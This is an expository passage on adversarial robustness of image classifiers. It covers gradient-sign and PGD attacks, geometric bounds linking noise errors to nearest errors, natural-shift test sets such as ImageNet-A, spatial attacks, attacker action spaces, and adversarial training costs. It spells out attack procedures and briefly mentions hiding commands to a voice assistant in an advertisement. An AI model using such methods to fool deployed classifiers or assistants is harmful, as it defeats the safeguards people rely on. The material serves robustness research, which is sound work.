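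For a linear classifier, this step is the best possible attack. With ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% for a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. For a neural network, the step only approximates the best attack, but it still caused an 89.4% error rate on MNIST with the same ε, and 87.15% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave much like linear models, since an attack that treats a network as linear should fail if the network is far from linear. Some researchers had guessed that extreme nonlinearity was the cause. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained two networks on digits with random noise of up to ε added to each pixel. These networks still got 86.2% and 90.4% of the attacked digits wrong, as expected if random noise almost never points in the attacker's direction.

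The one-step method assumes that the slopes stay the same all the way across the perturbation set. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recalculates them as it goes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Each step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ),

where α is a step size smaller than ε, and Π, the projection, moves a picture that has left the perturbation set back to the nearest point inside it. The full procedure is as follows.

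1. Start at a random point in the perturbation set around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every number by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Return any number that has moved too far to its limit. If a value began at 120 and can change by eight steps, for example, a move to 130 becomes 128.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops rising.
5. Start again from other random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

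With an ℓ2 limit, the attacker usually steps along the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks the total change to length ε whenever it is longer than that.

PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst point, because the loss can have many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but very similar in height, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjecture that no other attack based only on gradients will find much higher peaks, though they acknowledge that isolated ones may exist. Finding an error with PGD proves that the nearest error is at least that close, but failing to find one doesn't prove that there are none nearby.

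According to Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, these searches have shown that the loss around a typical picture is almost flat or straight in most directions and strongly curved in a few. Attacks tend to use the curved directions, and random noise rarely has much of a component along them. Different pictures also share many of these directions, so an attacker can compute one fixed pattern, called a universal adversarial perturbation, that makes a network mislabel most of the pictures it is added to. A network can therefore do badly even on the milder measure of accuracy, which uses one worst change for all pictures.

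### From the noise error rate to the nearest error

If noise and attacks push pictures across the same boundary, errors under noise should help predict how close the nearest error is. Ford and colleagues worked out this prediction for Gaussian noise, which changes each number in the picture by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

Take a picture x that a linear classifier labels correctly. The error set E is everything on the far side of the flat boundary, which is called a half-space, and the nearest error is at distance d(x, E). A noisy copy is an error if the noise carries it at least this far towards the boundary. Movement in that one direction also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many other directions there are. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below t. The error rate in noise, μ, is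 then

μ = Φ(−d(x, E)/σ), and so d(x, E) = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away. The total length of the noise is about σ√n, where n is the number of values in the picture. For a CIFAR-10 picture this is 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54, so a typical noisy copy is 24 times as far from the original as the nearest error. The noise moves each value by about 25 brightness steps, while an evenly spread change of length 0.23 moves each value by about one. If pictures had only three values, the noise would typically be 0.17 long, usually too short to reach the nearest error.

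The formula also shows why slightly lowering the error rate under noise does not move errors far away. Doubling the distance from 0.23 to 0.47 at the same σ would require reducing the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

Ford and colleagues tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Some were trained normally, some on pictures with Gaussian noise, and one CIFAR-10 model was trained adversarially. For each test picture, they found the noise level σ at which the model got 1% of noisy copies wrong, and used PGD to search for the nearest error and its distance d. Most results were close to the line d = 2.33σ. The adversarially trained model departed from it most, with errors further away than its performance in noise predicted.

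This is good evidence that the typical distance is about what a linear model would produce, but it is weaker evidence about individual pictures, because each point in the comparison is the median of 50 pictures. PGD also searched only to a distance of 1, so it could not find errors further away, and it may have missed nearer ones. An ImageNet photograph of a panda shows how much a single picture can differ. At σ = 0.08, a network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle", from which the linear model predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246. PGD found one at 0.189. But when PGD could target any wrong label, it found an "indri" (a kind of lemur) at 0.024. A half-space that close would contain 38% of the noisy copies. Unless the network made about that many errors on this panda, the indri region is not a half-space.

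### What holds for any shape

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is a theorem about error sets of every shape. It grew out of an old problem about fencing a field of a given area with as little fence as possible, for which the answer is a circle. In the Gaussian version, each set has a fixed probability μ of catching a noisy point, and the question is which set gains the least probability when it expands by ε in all directions. The answer is a half-space. For every error set E, therefore,

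P[ d(x′, E) ≤ ε ] ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ ),

where x′ is a noisy copy of the picture. The right-hand side reaches one half when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). So if μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before.

In the CIFAR-10 example, this means that at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% are within 0.47, although the model labels 99% of them correctly. No network can exceed these distances without a lower error rate in noise. Ford and colleagues took 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture and used PGD to search for the nearest error to each copy. For all five models, the median distances were close to the theoretical maximum. Adversarial training increased them on CIFAR-10, but mainly by reducing the error rate in noise.

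However, the inequality limits the distance from noisy copies to an error, and not the distance from the clean picture. An attacker usually starts from the clean picture. The inequality would allow a clean picture to sit in the middle of a large safe region while most of its noisy copies lay near the edge. For the clean picture, Ford and colleagues have to rely on the linear approximation and their experiments. (Randomized smoothing, a way to prove that small perturbations cannot change a prediction, uses the same geometry for a classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies.)

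### Are adversarial examples unavoidable?

A similar theorem would apply directly to clean pictures if they were spread out like noise. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves several results of this kind. The proofs rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point is close to any set that fills half the space.

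The surface of a sphere is the easiest case. If half of a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions is marked, extending the marked half by 0.1 leaves less than one part in 7 million of the surface uncovered. If a classifier labels no more than half the sphere "cow", then extending the rest of the sphere by 0.1 covers nearly everything, so almost none of the sphere is both inside the cow region and more than 0.1 from its edge. Perturbations of up to 0.1 can therefore cause errors on cow pictures unless the pictures are concentrated in the tiny part that remains. The theorem excludes this exception by assuming a limit on how densely the pictures of a class can be concentrated.

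Real pictures fit better inside a cube, where each number runs from 0 to 1. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, state the result for this case. If the classifier gives a class no more than half the cube, a random picture from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with a probability of at least

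1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class. Pictures spread evenly over the cube have U = 1, and at ε = 10 the guarantee is practically certain.

But U becomes enormous under mild restrictions. Suppose the pictures in a class can use only half of the brightness range at each of 150,528 values, and are spread evenly within those limits. They occupy 1 part in 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ of the cube, so U is about 10⁴⁵³¹³. At ε = 10, the other factor is about 10⁻¹³⁸, so the formula gives a number far below zero and guarantees nothing. A useful guarantee would require an ε of about 182, which is enough to change every value by almost half the brightness range. Recognisable photographs of cows are far more restricted than this imaginary class.

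*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have most of its probability in a very small volume. This is because a robust classifier needs a safety margin, and in high dimensions margins take up nearly all the volume. For example, reducing the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball by 1% removes all but about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of its volume. Data that already occupy a tiny volume can meet the volume requirement, but the classes must also be far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist.

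Measurements on real data suggest that concentration is at most part of the explanation. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated it from samples of real datasets and concluded that it is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes, which changed the number of dimensions but kept the subjects the same. As resolution increased, the classes occupied an exponentially smaller share of the space, which undermines the density assumption in most of the theorems. Attacks still became easier, both on ordinary networks and on ones built to be more robust. The study does not determine whether this comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

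### One error set, two measurements

Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples and errors in noise are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". Gilmer, a co-author, goes further in his slides, *The Robustness Problem*. He describes an adversarial example as simply the nearest error, says the distance to it is not a useful measure of robustness, and recommends studying distribution shift instead.

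The claim is at least right that small adversarial perturbations need no strange explanation. If a classifier makes any errors, every input has a nearest one, and with thousands of dimensions it can be very near even if errors are rare. The connection is also useful in practice. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a noise test would have given early warning that they were weak.

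Corruption robustness depends on how likely random noise is to land in the error set, while adversarial robustness depends on how far the image is from the nearest point in that set. You can calculate one from the other only if you know the shape of the error set. Three possible error sets around a CIFAR-10 image, with noise of σ = 0.1, show how much the two can differ.

| Error set | Distance to nearest error | Error rate in noise |
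|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 0.23 | 1% |
| Ball of radius 1 with its edge close to the picture | 0.01 | Almost 0% |
| Everything more than 5 away from the picture | 5 | Almost 100% |

The ball is much closer to the picture than the half-space is, but noisy copies almost never land in the ball, because they end up about 5.5 from the picture in directions that miss it. With the third error set, nearly every noisy copy causes an error, yet an attacker needs a change of length 5 to cause one.

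Real error sets seem to be closer to the half-space, at least for models with ordinary training. Adversarial training can change this because it targets the nearest errors and pushes them away. The clearest exception that Ford and colleagues found is an adversarially trained MNIST model. It resists small ℓ∞ perturbations, apparently because it learned to treat each pixel as either ink or no ink, which erases small changes. But it was less robust to Gaussian noise than an ordinary model, with 78.2% accuracy at σ = 0.3 compared with 96.9%. The half-space relation also applies only to noise that spreads evenly over all directions, so the derivation doesn't cover more structured changes such as fog.

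Gilmer's advice to ignore the nearest error therefore suits a system that faces only random noise, where an error that noise never reaches does no harm. An attacker needs only one error within reach, however small the region of errors around it. Suppose a developer tests a million noisy copies of a picture and finds no errors. The error rate is then probably below 3 in a million. If it is, and the error set is a half-space, the nearest error is at least about 4.5σ away. Without an assumption about the shape of the error set, the test doesn't guarantee any minimum distance.

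## How do style changes and natural adversarial examples differ from attacks?

The distance to the nearest error is useful to know when someone may change a picture slightly. It doesn't help with a photograph of a cow on a beach or an embroidered cow, because neither is a slightly changed copy of a picture the model already classifies correctly. Classifiers make many errors on pictures like these. One well-known set of such errors is called "adversarial", which is partly accurate because its makers chose the pictures by looking at a model's mistakes.

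### A test set made of one model's mistakes

The set is ImageNet-A, the collection of natural adversarial examples that includes the swimming alligator. Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that confusing any two would be a serious mistake, unlike confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier. They then collected images for these classes in four steps.

1. They downloaded photographs that users of sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr had labelled or tagged with the class.
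2. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph. If either network labelled any crop correctly, or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, they discarded the photograph.
3. They kept at most 15 photographs for each type of confusion, because a few mistakes, such as mixing up Persian cats and lynxes, were far more common than the rest.
4. They looked through what remained and picked clear photographs that showed only one of the classes.

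The researchers started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. Filtering with the networks left 8,925, and limiting repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452. The researchers then picked 80, about one in a thousand of the original photographs. The full set has 7,500 photographs, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students could classify about 90% of them.

A new ResNet-50, trained from scratch, classified 2.17% of the photographs correctly. Ordinary classifiers get at least 90% on the usual ImageNet photographs of the same classes, and random guessing would get 0.5%. The low score is unsurprising because two other ResNet-50s had failed on these photographs, but three networks with other designs did just as badly. DenseNet-121 scored 2.16%, VGG-19 2.11% and AlexNet 1.77%. The best score was 28.2%, from DeiT-base, a vision transformer, which is a type of network that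 works without the convolutions used in all the others.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that these models share weaknesses. Some probably come from the training photographs, which were the same for all the models. The researchers noticed that classifiers associate snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and a network of any design can learn such associations from photographs in which the two appear together. But the errors on ImageNet-A have no single cause that a model could learn to correct for. A ResNet-50 trained further on 80% of the set still scored below 2% on the other 20%.

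A companion set, ImageNet-O, contains 2,000 pictures of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes that ResNet-50 labelled with high confidence. For example, ImageNet has a class for triceratops but none for *Tyrannosaurus rex*. A good model should be less confident about these pictures than about pictures of things in those classes. The researchers mixed the ImageNet-O pictures with ImageNet photographs and measured how well low confidence identified them. A perfect detector would score 100% and a random one about 16.7%, the share of ImageNet-O pictures in the mixture. ResNet-50 scored 16.2% and DeiT-base 24.8%.

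### What filtering does to the score

Hendrycks and colleagues used networks only to select photographs for ImageNet-A. The person who photographed the alligator wasn't trying to fool ResNet-50, and nobody altered the pixels afterwards. The photographs were selected once, against one old design, and they stay the same even if a developer builds a model that does well on them. In an attack, the model comes first and the perturbation is made to defeat it. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) notes that a model can in theory overfit a fixed set of pictures, but an ideal adaptive test avoids this problem by computing new perturbations for every model.

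Filtering also changes what the score measures. Suppose the filter model gets 100 photographs wrong out of a pool of 1,000, and those 100 become the test set. Three other models, C, D and E, are then tested on them.

| Model | Errors in the pool | Errors shared with the filter | Accuracy on the pool | Accuracy on the filtered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 100 | 100 | 90% | 0% |
| C | 100 | 90 | 90% | 10% |
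| D | 100 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| E | 200 | 20 | 80% | 80% |

C and D are equally accurate on the pool, but their scores on the filtered set differ by 80 points. E makes twice as many errors as C on the pool, yet scores 70 points higher on the filtered set. The filtered score depends on how much a model's errors overlap with the filter's, so C's 10% does not estimate how often C would be right in use. Similarly, DenseNet-121's 2.16% does not mean that it would fail on 98% of the photographs people upload to iNaturalist.

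The same arithmetic limits how long a filtered set can stay hard. A model with only 20 errors in the whole pool cannot get more than 20 of the filtered photographs wrong, so it scores at least 80%. In general, a model's error rate on the filtered set is at most its error rate on the pool divided by the filter's error rate on the pool. Scores should therefore rise steeply once models become clearly better than the filter. The limit is not exact for ImageNet-A, because its makers also selected photographs by hand.

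In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 models and found that the trend in ImageNet-A scores changed sharply at ResNet-50's level of accuracy on ordinary photographs. Models below that level scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above it, each further percentage point on ordinary photographs came with a gain of at least 8% on ImageNet-A. On their other natural test sets, the initial drop was smaller, but later models closed the gap slowly. They therefore put ImageNet-A in a separate category, "adversarially filtered shifts", and fitted two lines to its results, whereas one was enough for the others.

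They point to an even faster recovery in language. SWAG, a test of everyday reasoning, was also filtered against models. When it appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%. So the shared weaknesses that Hendrycks and colleagues found are real, but they are specific to the models of that time, and low scores on a filtered set quickly go out of date.

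*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, has a similar origin. Its 544 prompts are easy for people but were built from questions that some model had already got wrong. Given several tries, the 18 models in the study could solve nearly all of the prompts, but they were often inconsistent across repeated tries and small variations in a prompt. The prompts form 136 families of four, and a model that is right 97% of the time would get all four right only 89% of the time if its mistakes were independent. A score that requires every variant to be right takes the worst result from a short list, so it resembles robust accuracy much more than ImageNet-A's score does.

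### Paintings, toys and sketches

A change of style alters a picture much more than an adversarial perturbation does, and it is usually made without reference to a model's output. ImageNet's annotators were instructed to exclude paintings and drawings. Hendrycks and colleagues collected these excluded kinds of images for ImageNet-R, the set of artistic renditions on which ResNet-50's error rose from 7.9% to 63.9%. They searched mainly on Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", paid crowd workers to select the images that showed the right object, and had graduate students check the labels. The 30,000 images cover 200 classes and include origami, tattoos, plush toys and scenes from video games.

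ImageNet-Sketch has 50 black-and-white images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) built it for *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* by searching Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name and deleting the wrong results by hand. Where fewer than 50 images remained, they added flipped and rotated copies. AlexNet classified 12% of the sketches correctly, compared with 56.5% of ImageNet photographs. It labelled a sketched stethoscope as a hook, a tricycle as a safety pin and an Afghan hound as a mop. Wang and colleagues suspect that AlexNet was responding to small parts of the drawing, such as the curve of the stethoscope or the texture of the dog's coat, and missing the overall shape.

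A sketch removes all the colour and most of the texture from an object, so it changes the image far more than the perturbation limits researchers study would allow. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* attacks its models with an ℓ∞ limit of only 0.5/255, half of one brightness step, because models with ordinary training are so easy to mislead. People have no trouble with either change. The sketch misleads AlexNet without any optimisation, but the tiny perturbation works only because an algorithm computed it for that model. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) therefore tests these changes separately, using ImageNet-C for corruptions, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch for styles, and the fast gradient sign method for attacks.

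How researchers collect the pictures also affects what the scores mean. ResNet-50's score of 36.1% on ImageNet-R is a reasonable estimate of how it would do on more renditions collected in the same way. Its score of about 2% on ImageNet-A mostly reflects the decision to discard every photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, so the lower score doesn't show that ImageNet-A represents the greater danger.

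### How much do more training pictures help?

Developers can reduce the effect of a natural shift by training on more varied pictures, if the extra pictures are of the right kind. ImageNet-21K has about 14 million labelled images, roughly ten times as many as the standard ImageNet training set. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on it first, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 2.17% to 11.41%. On ImageNet-R, the same kind of pretraining raised accuracy only from 36.1% to 37.2%.

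Training on about a billion Instagram images did help with renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to people posting renditions on Instagram, whereas ImageNet leaves them out. Another cartoon is hardly a shift for a network already trained on thousands of them. Taori and colleagues found the same pattern across more models. Extra training data gave the largest gains on ImageNet-R, up to 29.1 percentage points above what a model's accuracy on ordinary photographs would predict, but some models trained on far more data gained little.

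Changing the network's design can also improve results, sometimes by more than adding data does. ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50 trained on the same photographs, had an error of 58.7% on ImageNet-R, a bigger improvement than ImageNet-21K gave. On ImageNet-A, replacing the building blocks of ResNet-50 with a newer type raised accuracy to 14.59%, also more than the tenfold increase in data did. All these results date from 2019 to 2021, and developers now routinely train on much larger and more varied collections, so the scores are evidence about what helps but don't show what current models can do.

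Developers can prepare a model for a change of style, such as a change to cartoons, by collecting more pictures in that style, because the style stays the same while they collect them. They can't collect an attacker's perturbations in advance, because the attacker computes them against the finished model.

### The same rotations, by chance and by choice

Attacks, like natural changes, can be large and obvious. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width and height, as might happen when someone holds a camera at an angle. In one test they chose the rotation and shift at random. In another they tried a grid of 775 combinations on each picture and counted the picture as correct only if the network got every version right. They also tested an attacker who draws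 ten random combinations and keeps the one the network handles worst.

| Pictures | Unmodified | One random change | Worst of ten random changes | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

On ImageNet, random rotations and shifts lower the network's accuracy by 12.6 points, and the worst ones within the same limits lower it by 44.5. Accuracy also fell when Engstrom and colleagues added a wide black border to the pictures to keep anything from being cut off, so losing the edges doesn't explain the damage. With the border, accuracy was 73.6% without changes, 46.6% with random ones and 15.4% with the worst ones on the grid.

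The ImageNet network also falls between the hypothetical classifiers A, whose errors under ten corruptions were spread over all the pictures, and B, whose errors were concentrated on a few, but it is closer to B. If it were like A, with the same chance of error on every photograph and every try, it would classify only about 1% of the photographs correctly under all ten random changes. If it were like B, ten tries would do no more harm than one, and accuracy would stay at 63.4%. The measured accuracy was 47.8%. The network classifies many photographs correctly under most rotations and shifts, but enough are misclassified under some of them that an attacker gains by choosing which to apply.

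An attacker can find that weak spot without knowing the network's parameters. An attack that followed the gradient for 200 steps did worse than trying ten random changes, and left ImageNet accuracy at 63.1%, about the same as one random change. For small changes to individual pixels, Mądry and colleagues had found that gradient searches from different starting points reach similarly high peaks in the loss. Here the attacker controls only three numbers, the angle and the two shifts, and the loss has many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck.

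Training on randomly rotated and shifted pictures did little to protect the network against rotations and shifts chosen by an attacker. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under random changes from 63.4% to 68.6%, but accuracy under the worst change in a grid rose only from 31.4% to 32.9%. When Engstrom and colleagues instead drew ten changes for each training picture and trained on the worst, accuracy under the worst change in the grid reached 52.8%.

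### What can an attacker submit?

Even the rotation attack starts from a picture that someone else supplies, a restriction many real attackers don't have. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) define an adversarial example as any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it is close to some original. They sort attackers by which inputs each can submit, and call this the action space.

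| Action space | What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with a change nobody can detect | No convincing case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that would look or sound real to a person | Hiding a command to a voice assistant in an innocent-sounding advertisement |
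| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Attacks often don't need to be invisible. Viewers of the illegal boxing stream want the attack to succeed, so they put up with a cropped picture or a thick border. A spammer has even more freedom and can write the whole message from scratch. Small ℓp perturbations fit best in the first row, the only one for which Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system under threat. They accept that an attacker may prefer a less noticeable change, for example to avoid detection for longer, but most attackers can try an obvious change if a subtle one fails. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

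Gilmer and colleagues also tested how far a network's robustness within a perturbation limit extends beyond it. Mądry and colleagues had trained an MNIST network to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3, and other researchers had repeatedly failed to break it within that limit. When Gilmer and colleagues allowed changes of any size, but only to the background, the digits were still readable and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A simpler attack, which needed no access to the network's parameters or training data, drew a line across the image at a random angle. The median number of attempts before an error was six.

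This is strong evidence that a small-perturbation score doesn't measure security in general. The ball is still useful for research because every picture within a small enough ball keeps its original label, so a computer can check millions of altered pictures without asking a person what each one shows. For the wider action spaces, somebody has to decide whether the input still has the required content or still looks real, because there is no formula for either.

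In the simplest attack that Gilmer and colleagues describe, the test set attack, the attacker submits an unmodified picture and hopes that the model gets it wrong, trying repeatedly if the system allows it. Their example is Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. People with no apparent expertise in machine learning posted its mistakes on Twitter, including a granola bar and a traffic cone that it took for hot dogs. If this counts as an attack, a defence that lowers accuracy on unmodified pictures makes at least one attack easier.

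Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagrees with part of this reasoning in a separate subsection. He argues that the total number of possible errors matters little for security. It matters more whether errors are easy to find, whether they work repeatedly and whether different models share them.

The photographs in ImageNet-A would suit an attacker well by Goodfellow's criteria, because anyone can download them, they need no alteration, and many models get the same ones wrong. Suppose an online marketplace bans the sale of live alligators and uses a classifier to find the advertisements. A seller who has never heard of the ban uploads a photograph of an alligator swimming, and the classifier makes a natural error by labelling it "cliff". Another seller, who knows about the ban, uploads the same photograph from ImageNet-A because classifiers get it wrong, which makes it an attack with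 a content-constrained input. The two files are identical, so the marketplace cannot tell them apart by their pixels. But sellers who choose photographs without regard to the classifier get past it only as often as it fails on alligators, while the seller who knows about this photograph can get past it every time.

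## Does training against one kind of change protect against the other?

The marketplace in the last example can add the swimming alligator to its training photographs, and its next classifier will probably recognise it. But attackers can always compute new perturbations, so adversarial training computes fresh ones against the network's current parameters at every step. Adversarial training is the most widely used defence against small perturbations, so researchers have also tested it on most of the other kinds of change.

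### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss E[L(θ, x, y)] small. Adversarial training has a different goal, which Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write as

min_θ E [ max_{δ∈Δ} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here Δ is the set of permitted perturbations. The attacker chooses a perturbation from Δ for each picture to maximize the loss, and the developer chooses the model's parameters to minimize that loss. One training step approximates both the maximum and the minimum.

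1. Take a batch of labelled pictures, for example 128 of them.
2. Hold the parameters fixed. For each picture, search within the limit for the perturbation that raises the loss most, usually with PGD.
3. Keep the original labels. If the perturbed horse now looks like a deer to the network, its label is still "horse".
4. Compute how the loss on the perturbed pictures changes with each parameter, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it.
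5. Discard the perturbations and start again with the next batch.

Step 4 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes when the parameters do. Danskin's theorem justifies this. At the exact maximum, a tiny shift in the perturbation has almost no effect on the loss, so only the direct effect of the parameters matters. PGD finds the maximum only approximately, so the justification is also approximate.

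The search takes a lot of computation. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, used seven PGD steps for each picture, which requires eight gradient computations instead of the one in ordinary training. Training with a one-step attack requires only two. But Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, warn that one-step training sometimes produces a network that resists the one-step attack and still fails against PGD. They found one-step attacks adequate when ε is small.

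### How much protection, and at what cost?

The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defended networks by their accuracy under attack. Its standard test is AutoAttack, a collection of white-box and black-box attacks (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, *RobustBench*, 2020). If a more specialised attack reduces a network's accuracy further, the ranking uses the lower score. These are three of its results for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

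| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Leading entry (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The leading entry, by Bartoldson and colleagues, is a very wide network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. The runner-up, MeanSparse, modifies that network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a stronger attack.

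The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). Outside the leaderboard, Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced the last stage of the leading network and reports 91.9% clean accuracy and 76.4% robust accuracy. The robust accuracy was measured with a different set of attacks from the leaderboard's, and is 2.3 points higher than the original network's 74.1% under the same attacks. The new stage also disrupts the gradients that most attacks rely on, which makes its robust accuracy harder to measure.

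Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but the size of the loss depends on which ordinary network is used for comparison. The leading network's clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below that of RobustBench's ordinary network, which is smaller and was trained without synthetic images. It is 5.8 points below that of the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison, which scores 99.5%. The leading network mislabels about 6.3% of unmodified pictures, more than twelve times the best ordinary classifier's 0.5%.

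Bunzel made this comparison for all 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks in the same category. Their clean accuracy was on average 12.0 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. The average gap to an ordinary network of the same design was 7.6 points, although more than half of these comparisons used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The ten most robust networks were 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier. The average same-design gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

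### Why might robustness cost accuracy?

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a simple task in which the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a horse. One feature, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. Each weak feature then has a mean of +0.03 for cows and −0.03 for horses, so it is almost useless by itself.

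However, the average of the 10,000 weak features has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Its two means are therefore each three standard deviations from zero, and its sign gives the right label 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the average for a cow from +0.03 to −0.03, and the same classifier is then right 0.13% of the time. The attack hardly affects x₁, which would have to move from +1 to −1 to indicate the wrong label.

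A classifier that relies on x₁ is 95% accurate with or without an attack. One that is more accurate without an attack is less robust to one. An input where x₁ indicates "cow" and the weak features indicate "horse" could be one of the unusual horses whose x₁ is wrong, or an ordinary cow that someone has attacked. The two kinds of input have exactly the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart.

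In 5% of the clean data, x₁ is wrong and the weak features are right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of these inputs wrong, so it must follow the weak features over x₁ in at least four fifths of them. Under attack, x₁ and the weak features disagree in the same way on 95% of inputs, but now the weak features are wrong. The classifier therefore gets at most a fifth of those inputs right, which limits its robust accuracy to 19%. In general, a classifier with a clean error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, so a clean accuracy of 96% allows a robust accuracy of at most 76%.

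More training data cannot remove this conflict, because the conflict is part of the data distribution. In experiments with real pictures, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST, and lowered it when there were many. The perturbed pictures help a network with little data ignore accidental patterns, but they also keep it from using the weak features that would improve its clean accuracy when data is plentiful.

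The theorem applies only to tasks like this one. Nobody has shown that classifying photographs of animals involves the same trade-off, and people recognise the animals with or without a small perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues describe another simple task in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate and fragile one. Adversarial training finds the robust one without losing accuracy.

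### Useful features that are easy to alter

Ilyas and colleagues argue that real photographs contain many features like the weak ones in this task. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Each picture is labeled +1 or −1, and they classify features using two averages.

- **Useful:** E[y·f(x)] is greater than zero, so the feature tends to agree with the label.
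- **Robustly useful:** E[min_{δ∈Δ} y·f(x + δ)] is greater than zero, so it still tends to agree after the worst permitted perturbation.

A non-robust feature is useful by the first definition but fails the second. In the cow-and-horse task, the average agreement between x₁ and the label is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 before the attack and 0.84 after it. For each weak feature, the average falls from 0.03 to −0.03. Ordinary training uses only the average before the attack, so it doesn't favor an animal's outline over a faint pattern in its fur if both predict the label equally well.

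Ilyas and colleagues tested this with two experiments on CIFAR-10. In the first, they built a training set containing mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. For each training picture, they took another picture at random and gradually changed it until it produced nearly the same activations in that network's last internal layer as the training picture did. They gave the changed picture the training picture's label, then trained a new network on the changed pictures without attacks. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one. The robust accuracies below are for ℓ2 attacks on the ordinary test pictures.

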